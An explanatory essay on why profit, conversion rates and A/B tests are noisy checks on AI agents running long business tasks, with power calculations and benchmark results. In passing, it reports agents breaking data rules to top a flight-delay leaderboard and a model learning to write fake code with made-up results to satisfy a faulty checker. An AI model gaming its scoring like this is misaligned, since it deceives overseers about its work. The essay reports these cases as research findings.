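# Profit, conversion and A/B-test results as checks on long business tasks done by AI agents

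## What an outcome check is asked to show

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, writing emails, placing orders and changing prices, then looking at the results and acting again. Some agents work through thousands of steps, and running a small business is one of the tasks people give them. Owners and developers who want to know whether the agent did well tend to look first at the figures the business produces, such as profit, sales and the share of visitors who buy. How well those figures measure the agent's performance depends partly on statistics and partly on what else affects the business.

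Suppose an agent manages a small online shop for three months. It chooses the stock, sets the prices, writes the product pages, answers customers and reorders from suppliers, and the shop makes a profit of $1,200. The profit alone doesn't show whether the agent did good work. Perhaps it did, or perhaps a competitor closed in the second month and its customers had nowhere else to go. The agent may also have bought well but priced badly, when a competent shopkeeper would have made $4,000 in the same quarter.

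The three months from the first order to the final balance are one run, which is one complete attempt by an agent at a long task. The $1,200 is an outcome metric, a number that comes from the world (or a simulator) after the work is done. An owner makes an outcome check by using that number to decide whether the work was good, without reading the work.

### Profit, tests and reading

Suppose the same agent also has to write a small program that calculates the sales tax on each order. A programmer can run the program on fifty orders and compare its answers with the correct tax, prepared in advance. This is an exact check. If the tests are correct and cover the cases that matter, it shows within seconds whether the program works, and luck doesn't affect the result because a program that passes today will pass tomorrow. Wei uses coding problems as an example in *Asymmetry of verification and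 verifier’s law*, an essay on tasks that are easier to check than to do: reading code for mistakes is tedious, but good test cases let anyone check a solution quickly.

Exact checks can be correct and still leave things out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied code changes that AI agents wrote for real software projects and that passed automated tests. Its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, so the figure is not an upper limit on what such agents can do. It does show that tests can miss much of what programmers consider good work. Running the tests again would not help, because they would leave out the same things.

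The other alternative to an outcome check is to read the record of the agent's run, which consists of saved messages, tool calls (the agent's commands to other software), orders and notes. A retail expert reading it can see that the agent compared three suppliers before ordering, or that it promised a delivery date it had no reason to believe. Some mistakes appear only in this record, such as a missed sale, which leaves no entry in the accounts. During Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which a language model ran a small shop in the company's office, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

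Reading is slow, though, and takes longer as the task gets longer. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on running a simulated vending-machine business. A run can last 2,000 messages. It typically takes five to ten hours and uses around 25 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), many of them repeated because the model is given its recent history again at each step. A person who spent one minute on each message of a full run would need more than thirty hours. The main score is a single number that adds up the cash in hand, the cash still in the machine and the unsold stock at its wholesale price.

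Profit is appealing mostly because it takes a second to read, however long the agent worked, and the reader needs no knowledge of retail. Producing the figure still means waiting three months and paying for the stock, and a second run takes another three months. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check and so, on his argument, easy to train an AI system on: agreement on what a good solution is, speed, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a score that ranks solutions instead of passing or failing them. Profit does well on the last of these, and a spreadsheet can easily hold many profit figures at once. People can also agree on the amount, though they may not agree that it measures good work. The weak point is noise. By low noise, Wei means that the result of the check should track the quality of the solution as closely as possible. How closely profit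 tracks the quality of shopkeeping is an empirical question that can't be settled from the $1,200 figure alone.

A better argument for outcome metrics than their low cost is that they can credit good strategies that an expert would reject. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) contrasts two sources of reward for an AI system that learns by trial and error. In human prejudgement, an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. Grounded rewards come from the environment itself, and the paper's examples include profit and sales. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement usually caps performance, because an agent cannot discover a better strategy if the rater fails to appreciate it. In the shop, an experienced retailer might mark down an odd pricing scheme on sight, but if customers turned out to like it, the accounts would show its success.

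This is a fair point against relying on expert readers alone. But Silver and Sutton have in mind agents that act and adapt over a long stream of experience, where good and bad luck have many chances to even out. An owner with one quarter's accounts has much weaker evidence. Wei's example of a claim that is harder to check than to make is a new diet. Anyone can propose one in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. A business strategy looks more like the diet than like the sales-tax program.

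### One number, three questions

The owner may also want quite different things from the $1,200. At least three questions get asked of it:

1. Was this run's work good?
2. Is this agent better, on average, than another agent?
3. Did this particular decision help?

Each is about a different quantity, and evidence that answers one of them can be nearly useless for the others.

To judge the agent's decisions in these three months, the owner would need to know the average profit they would have earned with the same stock, prices and replies to customers but different weather, visitors and supplier delays. The owner would then compare that average with what a competent alternative would have earned in the same conditions. But a real quarter happens only once, so the owner can observe the $1,200 but not the average.

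Whether the agent is better than another is a question about the two agents, and this run matters only as a sample of what one of them does. The quantity is the difference between two averages, each over many runs of the same task. An owner who is choosing an agent for next year wants this one, and should expect the better agent to have some bad quarters. If each agent has had one run, the owner can subtract one profit from the other but has no idea how much either would vary on a second attempt. (Given that variation, a standard formula yields the number of runs a comparison needs.)

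Whether a particular decision helped is a narrower question. If an agent rewrote the main product page in week five, the effect of the new page is the difference between what visitors did when they saw it and what the same visitors would have done in the same weeks if they had seen the old one. Total profit is a poor measure of this effect because it also reflects many other decisions. But there can be far more data, because each visitor is an observation, rather than each quarter. Even a shop that has been run only once may have had 10,000 visitors, and the agent could have shown half of them the old page. The owner might therefore learn a lot about the page but almost nothing about whether this agent is better than its rival. An agent whose page tests all succeed can still buy stock that doesn't sell.

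### The statistical terms, with the shop as the example

As a made-up example, if the owner could put the same agent through the same kind of three months five times, the profits might be $1,200, −$300, $2,100, $400 and $600. The mean, or average, is $800. The between-run standard deviation, which describes how far a single run's result typically lies from the mean, is about $900. Dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, about 1.1, which can be used to compare the spread for a tiny shop with that for a large one. If a second agent's true average were $450 higher than the first agent's, the gap would be half of the between-run standard deviation, or a standardised difference (d) of 0.5.

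The standard error, which is easy to confuse with the standard deviation, describes how far the mean of the five runs is likely to lie from the mean of an endless series of runs. The owner can estimate it by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs, which gives about $400. Habibzadeh (2025) writes in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* that the standard deviation reflects the dispersion of the data and the standard error the precision of the mean. He adds that many authors report the standard error, which is always the smaller of the two, to make their data look less variable than they are. Even if a chart shows error bars of $400 around $800, the next single quarter will still typically miss the average by about $900. With only one run, the owner cannot calculate a standard deviation from the results.

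Random noise is the part of an outcome that changes by chance from one run to the next, for example because of a rainy week or an unusually large order. It tends to average out over many runs. Systematic bias pushes results in the same direction every time, so more runs don't remove it. If all five quarters ran from October to December, Christmas sales would have made each one overstate what to expect in the rest of the year. Accounting can also introduce bias. If the owner counts unsold stock at the price the agent paid for it, as the Vending-Bench score does, an agent that buys too much of an unpopular product will look richer than it is in every run.

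Confounding occurs when something other than the agent's work also affects the outcome and the data can't separate the two effects. Suppose a popular video mentioned the shop's best product in the same week that the agent rewrote the product page. Sales rose, but the accounts can't show how much of the rise came from the video and how much from the page. Advertising figures can have the same problem. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Power Analysis is Essential* that Google Ads intentionally aims an ad at users who are more likely to click on it. Two ads can therefore reach different kinds of people, and a difference in clicks doesn't prove that one ad is better.

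An A/B test is the standard remedy when the question concerns one decision. The shop randomly assigns visitors to the old or new page over the same period and compares what they do. The usual measure is the conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy or take some other desired action. If 60 out of 2,000 visitors buy, the rate is 3%. As Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments*, random assignment balances the other influences between the two groups, so that apart from random noise only the change can explain a difference. Both groups would include roughly equal numbers of visitors who had seen the video.

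Business results are still noisy, so an outcome check can give a false positive by approving poor work or a false negative by rejecting good work. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the same terms for automated checkers, which can accept incorrect answers or reject correct ones. A shop owner makes the first error by approving an agent's poor management because a competitor happened to close and profit rose, and the second by dismissing a sound agent after an unlucky quarter.

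A false positive in an A/B test is a declared difference between two pages that actually sell equally well. The simulation in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Monte Carlo Simulations in A/B Testing* (2024) gives both groups the same 10% conversion rate, so any statistically significant difference must be a false alarm. "Statistically significant" usually means that a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up no more than 5% of the time if the pages were equal. The chance that a significant result is false also depends on how often new ideas work and on the power of the test, so it can differ from 5%. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) found the two percentages confused in textbooks and in the documentation of companies that sell testing software.

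Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists, and it depends heavily on the size. With 5,000 visitors on each page and the usual 5% threshold, the shop would have a power of nearly 80% if the new page raised the conversion rate from 3% to 4%. If the rate rose only to 3.1%, the power would be about 6%, barely more than the rate of false alarms when the pages are identical. The same kind of calculation applies when an owner compares two agents by their quarterly profits, but the sample consists of runs instead of visitors, and the owner will seldom have even ten.

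## The statistics of one run and of many

A quarter's profit is weak evidence about the agent that earned it. A few formulas quantify how weak it is, and all of them depend on d, the standardised difference between two agents.

### The evidence in one profit figure

Suppose that before the quarter begins, the owner of the online shop thinks the agent is equally likely to be a strong manager, which would average $1,200 a quarter in the long run, or a mediocre one, which would average $750. In either case, results follow a normal distribution with a between-run standard deviation of $900. The two averages are therefore half a standard deviation apart, so d is 0.5. The shop then makes $1,200, the strong manager's average.

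To weigh this result, the owner compares how likely it would be if the agent were strong and if it were mediocre. The height of a normal curve at z standard deviations from its centre is proportional to exp(−z²/2). The strong agent's curve is centred at $1,200, so z is 0 and the expression equals 1. The mediocre agent's curve is centred d standard deviations away, so the expression equals exp(−d²/2). Dividing the first value by the second gives the likelihood ratio, exp(d²/2).

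When the agents' averages are half a standard deviation apart (d = 0.5), the ratio is 1.13, which raises the owner's confidence that the agent is strong from 50% to about 53%. With a gap of one standard deviation, the ratio would be 1.65 and the confidence would rise to about 62%. With a gap of two, it would rise to 88%.

An unusual result carries more information. For a profit x standard deviations above the mediocre agent's average, the likelihood ratio is exp(dx − d²/2). With d still at 0.5, a profit of $2,550 would raise the owner's confidence that the agent is strong to 71%, but even a strong agent does that well only about once in fifteen quarters. A loss of $600 would lower that confidence only to 29%.

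Independent runs multiply the evidence. If n quarters average $1,200, the ratio is exp(nd²/2), so at d = 0.5 the owner needs 24 such quarters, or six years, to go from 50% to 95%. At d = 1, six quarters would be enough. A real owner's problem is harder, because they wouldn't know the two averages or the spread.

### One run against another

An owner might instead give two agents one quarter each and keep the one that earns more. Because the variances of independent results add, the difference between the two profits has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. The better agent therefore earns more with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This probability is 56% at d = 0.2, 64% at d = 0.5 and 76% at d = 1, compared with 50% for picking an agent by coin toss.

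In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how much results vary when AI agents repeat the same task. Each agent received a working program that predicts flight delays and edited it to improve its predictions. The researchers then scored each edited program on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They combined three agent programs with two language models and ran each of the six combinations 52 times, with the same data, instructions and computing budget. The standard deviation between runs of the same combination was typically 0.0107, larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst of the six average scores.

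Replacing one of the two models with a larger one from the same family raised the average score by 0.87 standard deviations. With that gap, the formula predicts that comparing one run of each would favour the smaller model 27% of the time, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found 28%. Averaging three runs of each was still unreliable when the gap was smaller. When they compared two agent programs on the same model, the weaker program had the higher three-run average in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Their study covers a single machine-learning task and the score isn't profit, so a shop's results may not vary by the same amount.

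The swings can be larger on business software. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long office workflows. On an expense reimbursement task, one model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Another scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A third scored 0.10 every time, so a poor result isn't always due to chance. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the swings to path dependence, meaning that an early step changes which later steps are possible.

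In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at coding tasks and found that two attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one pair, the first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run planned to search for a piece of code and the other to check the source. The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Both runs used a temperature of zero, at which a model should always choose its most likely next word, but small differences in the computation still made them diverge.

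Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify these differences, but leave longer tasks to future work. Their expectation is plausible for an agent that picks its suppliers in the first week. However, a long run also has more customers, and the random differences in their choices partly cancel out, so it isn't obvious which effect is larger in a shop.

### How many runs a comparison needs

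Averaging several runs of each agent reduces the influence of luck. With n runs per agent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n), measured in between-run standard deviations. For significance at the usual 5% level, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors. A true gap of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because luck lowers the observed gap as often as it raises it. For 80% power the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. This gives

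d = 2.80 × √(2/n), and therefore n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The table applies the rule to a business whose profit has a coefficient of variation of 1, meaning the standard deviation equals the average. A true difference of 20% of the average is then d = 0.2.

| True difference in average profit | d | Better agent ahead after one run each | Runs per agent for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 53% | about 1,570 |
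| 20% | 0.2 | 56% | about 390 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 64% | about 63 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 76% | about 16 |

A 20% difference in profit would matter to almost any retailer, but detecting it with quarterly runs would take each agent nearly a century. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the coefficient of variation, so a steadier business with a coefficient of 0.5 needs one-fourth as many, about 98 per agent, to detect the same difference.

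Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the same rule with 16 in place of 15.7. They calculate that detecting the change to the larger model takes 21 runs per side, and that separating the best and worst agent programs takes 39 runs of each on the larger model and 113 on the smaller one. They chose these differences after seeing the data, which tends to make the counts too low. They advise anyone planning a comparison to start from the smallest difference that would change a decision.

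Many tests of agents stop at five runs or fewer. With n = 5, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 1.8 standard deviations, but it assumes that the owner already knows the standard deviation. A t-test allows for the uncertainty of estimating the standard deviation from so few runs. With that test, five runs per agent give 80% power only if the true difference is at least about two standard deviations, or $1,800 a quarter in the example shop. If the true difference is half a standard deviation, the power is about 11%.

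A significant result from so few runs also exaggerates the agent's advantage. With five runs each, the observed gap is significant only if it is at least about 1.5 times the standard deviation estimated from those runs. An agent whose true advantage is half a standard deviation therefore passes the test only if its measured advantage is about three times that large.

Some published tests of agents need far fewer runs than the table suggests because each run averages results from many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that 9 runs per agent can detect an improvement of two percentage points and 36 runs an improvement of one point, which is what 15.7/d² gives for their typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. Each of their runs covers 500 separate coding tasks, so much of the luck on individual tasks cancels out within a run. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning problems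 from operations research, also found a modest spread in scores averaged over many tasks, with a largest standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points over three repeats. The paper presents these figures as descriptive estimates, without confidence intervals, because it has only three runs. A shop's quarterly profit is the result of one long task, so an owner can't rely on either paper's run counts.

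The owner also cannot safely use the standard deviation measured for another agent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) repeated two sets of agent tests and found that score stability varied considerably with task complexity and model ability. A pilot with the agents and kind of shop in question gives a more relevant estimate, although five runs will measure the spread only roughly.

The ninety or so trading days in a quarter shouldn't be counted as ninety independent observations, because a single decision by the agent can affect all of them. If it signs up an unreliable supplier in week one, that can affect results for the rest of the quarter. A longer quarter averages out quiet and busy days, but only fresh runs can show how often the agent makes that mistake. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language model tests, describes a similar limit.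 It divides the variance of a test score into a part that comes from which questions are in the test and a part that comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Asking each question again reduces only the second part. In the paper's worked example, endless repetition would remove only two thirds of the variance.

A simulator can reduce the number of runs needed. The owner can give both agents the same seed, the number that fixes a simulator's random draws, so that they start with the same pattern of weather and demand. The owner can then compare their profits seed by seed, much as Miller recommends comparing two models question by question. If the two profits have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the number of runs per agent falls to 15.7(1 − ρ)/d², so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. The reduction is small if most of the variation comes from the agents' own choices.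 Outside a simulator, the owner can't replay a quarter with the same customers.

Shared conditions can also make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose one agent opens ten shops in the same December, and a strong Christmas raises profits at all ten. If this gives their profits a correlation of 0.5, their average is no more precise than that of two independent shops. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test that asks many questions about the same passages. Treating the questions as independent made the standard error about a third of its proper size.

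### Rare ruin and other extreme results

The formulas above assume a normal distribution. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this assumption on their twelve groups of ten runs, and eleven groups passed. But ten runs can reveal only large departures from normality, and averages over 500 tasks tend towards a normal distribution however the individual results are distributed. Business profits may have heavy tails, meaning that extreme results are far more common than under a normal distribution.

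A cautious agent might make $300 every quarter, while a reckless one makes $500 in 95% of quarters but loses $10,000 in the other 5%, when it fills the warehouse with goods that don't sell. On average, the reckless agent loses $25 a quarter. If the owner tries each agent for five quarters, there is a 77% chance that the reckless one avoids a large loss. The accounts would then show a profit of $500 every quarter for the reckless agent and $300 for the cautious one. Both standard deviations would be zero, so an owner who put them into the formula would conclude that a single run was enough and hire the reckless agent.

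Analysts often use the median when some results are extreme, because those results have little effect on it. Here it would make the comparison worse, since the reckless agent has the higher median. If one bad quarter could bankrupt the owner, the rate of disasters matters more than the typical profit and needs a separate estimate.

If an agent fails in a proportion p of runs, the chance that n independent runs have no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance equal to 5%. This upper limit is 95% after one clean run and still 45% after five, so an agent that goes bankrupt in almost half of its runs could pass a five-run trial without a failure. It takes 59 clean runs to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. For larger samples, the limit is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the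 rule of three.

Comparing two agents' failure rates takes even more runs. The owner would need about 430 per agent to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10% with 80% power. All these figures also depend on the test conditions being similar to those of later use. If suppliers never go out of business in the simulator, fifty-nine clean runs give little information about how the agent would cope when one does.

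A few unusually high scores can also increase the number of runs needed. In the flight-delay study, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data that the agent was supposed to use only for checking its work. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores. Removing them lowered the typical standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107. Because the required number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation, keeping these runs, about 3% of the total, would have raised it by roughly half.

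### Reporting the best of several runs

Running an agent five times and publishing only the best result makes the agent look better than it is. If results are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above it. For an agent that averages $800 with a standard deviation of $900, the best of three runs would average about $1,560 and the best of five about $1,850.

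The bias is large enough to decide a comparison between two identical agents. If one is scored by its best of five runs and the other by a single run, each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest, so the first agent wins with probability 5/6, or about 83%.

Success rates inflate in the same way. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its tasks at the first attempt. The figure rises to 52.9% if a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, and falls to 15.5% if all five must succeed. All three figures are correct, so a reader who sees only one needs to know how it was counted.

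Keeping the best of several attempts can still be sensible. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made three attempts, rejected any that broke the rules and kept the best remaining program, the median score rose by 0.0081, about three quarters of a standard deviation. Most of this gain was real for flights from the same year, because the random error in scoring a program was about twenty times smaller than the spread between runs. On flights from the following year, the gain shrank to 0.0022.

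Repeatable gains are harder to separate from luck in a shop's profit. A good program and the price list from the best quarter can be used again, but the rainy week that kept a rival's customers at home can't be reproduced. The simplest protection is to choose the agent or price list using one set of runs and estimate its profit from new ones. Choosing by score alone is also risky if the highest scorers are the most likely to have cheated, as they were in the flight-delay study.

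### Noisy outcomes as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned above-average rewards. Developers could use a shop's profit as the reward. Even though profit is too noisy to judge an agent on one quarter, it could still train one, because the changes to the model only need to favor better actions on average over many runs.

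If luck is as likely to raise the reward as to lower it, whatever the agent does, its effects tend to cancel in the average reward over many runs. With 10,000 runs of each of two pricing habits, the smallest detectable difference under the 15.7/d² rule is about 0.04 standard deviations. The learner can pick up a small advantage that no single quarter would reveal, but a verdict on any one quarter remains just as unreliable.

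Suppose a developer uses a pass-or-fail reward that passes every quarter with a profit above $975, halfway between the strong agent's $1,200 and the mediocre agent's $750. Strong management then earns the reward 60% of the time and mediocre management 40% of the time, so the reward misjudges a single quarter in two cases out of five. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training with unreliable rewards and found that whether the model improves depends on the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.20. When the difference is above zero, as it is here, the model improves, though more slowly than with a perfect check. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Their experiments on programming tasks, with errors added at random, reproduced the predicted boundary at zero.

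In practice, random errors can slow training, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that they also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Tolerance varies widely between models. One model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after experimenters reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. Another collapsed when they reversed 30%.

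Averaging over more runs doesn't reduce systematic bias. If Christmas adds $300 to every test quarter and the standard deviation is $900, the standard error of the average falls to $300 after nine runs and to $90 after a hundred, but the bias is still $300. In a comparison of two agents this bias may cancel, since both traded over Christmas. A bias that rewards a certain behaviour won't cancel if one agent behaves that way more than the other, and training will reinforce the behaviour.

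In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic and deliberately introduced faults into the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the models' final performance. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write imitation computer code with made-up results. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finished with 0.6% of its answers correct, against 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", which fits easily into a correct solution, the figure was 64.3%.

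A checker's overall error rate didn't predict how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one, then narrowed it so that the only wrong answers it accepted were those that were too high, or those that were too low. The narrower checkers made fewer mistakes at the start of training but led to worse results. If a shop agent were trained on a score that valued unsold stock at its purchase price, it would have no reason to avoid overbuying, and further training wouldn't provide one.

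Developers can correct some bias if they know how often the reward is wrong. Cai and colleagues' formula subtracts the false-positive rate from the reward, then divides the result by one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. In the $975 example, where both rates are 40%, each rewarded quarter would count as 3 and each unrewarded one as −2. Well-managed quarters then correctly average 1 and badly managed ones 0, but individual rewards vary five times as widely as before. To measure the error rates in a shop, somebody would first have to establish by other means which quarters were well managed. The formula also wouldn't fix the faulty arithmetic checkers, because their error rates changed as the model learned to exploit them.

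Meta has trained a model on a real business outcome at a scale few other companies could match. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues assembled about 7 million pairs of past ads that differed only in their text, each ad with at least 2,000 views. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which predicts which of two texts will attract more clicks. It was right for only about 57% of new pairs, which is about as reliable as comparing two agents by one run each at d = 0.25. But training on this weak signal over many steps still produced a model that wrote better ads. In a ten-week randomised test with 34,849 advertisers, those given the new model got a click rate 6.7% higher than those given a model trained to imitate selected ads.

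Jiang and colleagues also ran into bias. Past a certain point in training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, so the team used a second reward model and human raters to choose a version from before the decline. Advertisers ultimately want sales, but purchases were so rare that the conversion rate was far noisier than the click rate, even with Facebook's data. The team therefore trained on clicks from the start, accepting the risk that the ad with the most clicks might not be the one that sells most.

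## Simulated businesses run several times by the same agent

Researchers can restart a simulated shop from the same opening balance as often as they can afford the computing, so simulators should be the best place to measure how much an agent's profit varies between runs. But the builders of the best-known simulators have run each agent only three to six times, and a single run can cost hundreds of dollars.

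### The original Vending-Bench

In the 2025 version of Vending-Bench, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep a vending machine in place. It searches the web for wholesalers, emails them and orders snacks and drinks, which arrive a few days later. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies using facts about the real companies. A second agent stands in for the human worker who would stock the machine, set the prices and collect the cash.

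The simulator uses a formula in place of customers. For each product, GPT-4o supplies the normal daily sales, a reference price and an elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of 1.5, a price of $2.20 cuts sales by 15%, to 8.5 cans. The simulator adjusts this figure for the weekday, the month and the weather, and lowers it by up to half if the machine offers too many products. It then adds random noise, rounds the result and limits it to the number in stock.

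Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. OpenAI's o3-mini came second with an average of $907 and a worst run of $369. Both models are long out of date, but their results still show how much the same agent's performance can vary between runs.

The summary figures allow a rough estimate of that spread. Sonnet's five runs add up to about $11,090, and only three of them ended above the starting $500. The other two must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three good runs averaged about $3,375. The standard deviation is then at least $1,580, and the coefficient of variation at least 0.71. By the 15.7/d² rule, detecting a 20% improvement in average net worth would then take about 200 runs per agent.

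The human baseline is a single run by a person who had never seen the task. They operated the machine for five hours through a chat window and finished with $844. Sonnet's average was $1,374 higher, but the standard error of that average is at least $700, so with five runs the gap would not be statistically significant even if the person's score were exact. The person's run beat every model's worst run, but Backlund and Petersson point out that each model had five chances to do badly and the person had only one. They also expect people's results to vary much less than models', which is plausible, but a single run can't confirm it.

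Net worth also depended on how long each agent traded. Runs were limited by messages, not days, so an agent that used few messages per day could keep the business open longer. The person's run covered 67 simulated days, while o3-mini reached 222.

The scoring rule also affected the results. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini finished with more than $500 in cash, and a different run had the highest net worth. In the latter, Sonnet kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage, and the score counted the growing stock at its purchase price.

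### Vending-Bench 2 and its leaderboard

Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, replaced the benchmark with a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. Agents trade for a full simulated year unless they go bankrupt, and are scored only on their final bank balance. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the terms of a deal. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business and unhappy customers demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

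The leaderboard gives each model's average over five runs and a ± figure, but no individual results. It doesn't specify whether the ± is a standard deviation or a standard error. With five runs, the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24, times the standard error, so the table shows the coefficient of variation under each reading for the five highest averages in late September 2026.

| Model | Average final balance | Published ± | Coefficient if ± is a standard deviation | Coefficient if ± is a standard error |
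|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Whether the ± is a standard deviation or a standard error, these agents' results vary much less between runs than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did in the first version. Detecting a 20% improvement on Claude Opus 5 would take about 14 runs per agent if the ± is a standard deviation and about 69 if it is a standard error. GPT-6 Astra's first-place lead over Claude Opus 5 is statistically significant only if the ± is a standard deviation. The lead is then 4.1 times the standard error of the difference, compared with 1.8 times on the other reading, and the threshold for significance with five runs each is about 2.3.

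Claude Opus 5, in second place, leads Claude Opus 4.7, in third, by $245, so their order is close to arbitrary. Confirming a true gap of that size would take about 750 runs of each model, or about 3,800 on the less favourable reading. Five runs are enough to detect very large differences. Grok 4.3 averaged $35 and Grok 4.6 averaged $9,047, a gap too large to plausibly be due to luck.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models, with six runs each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Andon Labs says this is the first time a Grok model has beaten the newest Claude Opus. The post gives no ± for the new averages. If Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 varied as much as Claude Opus 5, the $1,302 gap between them would be at most about 1.1 standard errors, so a repeat could easily reverse their order.

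According to the post, a simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. The two averages differ by $1,087. If both models vary as the leaderboard's ± for Astra suggests, confirming a true difference of that size would take either 16 or 77 runs of each model, at a total cost of roughly $15,000 or $70,000. An AI company could afford that, but a shop owner wouldn't spend $70,000 to find out which agent earns $1,087 more a year.

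Andon Labs also has agents compete at the same location, where they can start price wars or trade with each other. GPT-6 Sol won three of four such games against Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, which Andon Labs notes matches the solo results. This is weak support for those results, because if the three agents were equally good, one of them would still win at least three games a third of the time. An agent's balance in a competitive game also depends on its rivals, so it can change when a different agent joins, even if the original agent plays exactly as before.

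### CEO-Bench

An agent running a simulated software company can fail in far more ways than one running a vending machine. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of a fictional subscription business, NovaMind, for 500 days. The agent begins with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops. The agent writes programs that set prices, buy advertising, fund research, adjust computing capacity and negotiate with large customers. It can also query a database of orders, cancellations and complaints.

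The simulated customers belong to 26 groups, and each customer has a budget and a minimum quality that rises with the price. They subscribe if the product meets that minimum and cancel when no available plan does. The agent can't see these thresholds, so it has to infer them from who joins and who leaves. Chance determines how many potential customers appear each day, how long research takes and how much it improves the product. A competitor occasionally raises what customers expect, and it also matches part of the agent's improvements.

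The balance on any given day can mislead about how a run will end, because spending comes weeks before the revenue it produces. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 but ended at $12.63 million. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million partway through one run, yet none of its runs finished with more than about $33,000.

Final cash also doesn't measure whether the business could continue. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced its customer base to zero by day 420 in its best run and still got the second-highest score. Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers midway through its best run and came third. Letting customers go can be a reasonable plan when the simulation ends on day 500, but a real owner who did this would have cash and no ongoing business.

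Chen and colleagues ran each of sixteen models three times. They plot all three runs, but rank the models by the best one.

| Model | Bankrupt runs out of three | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
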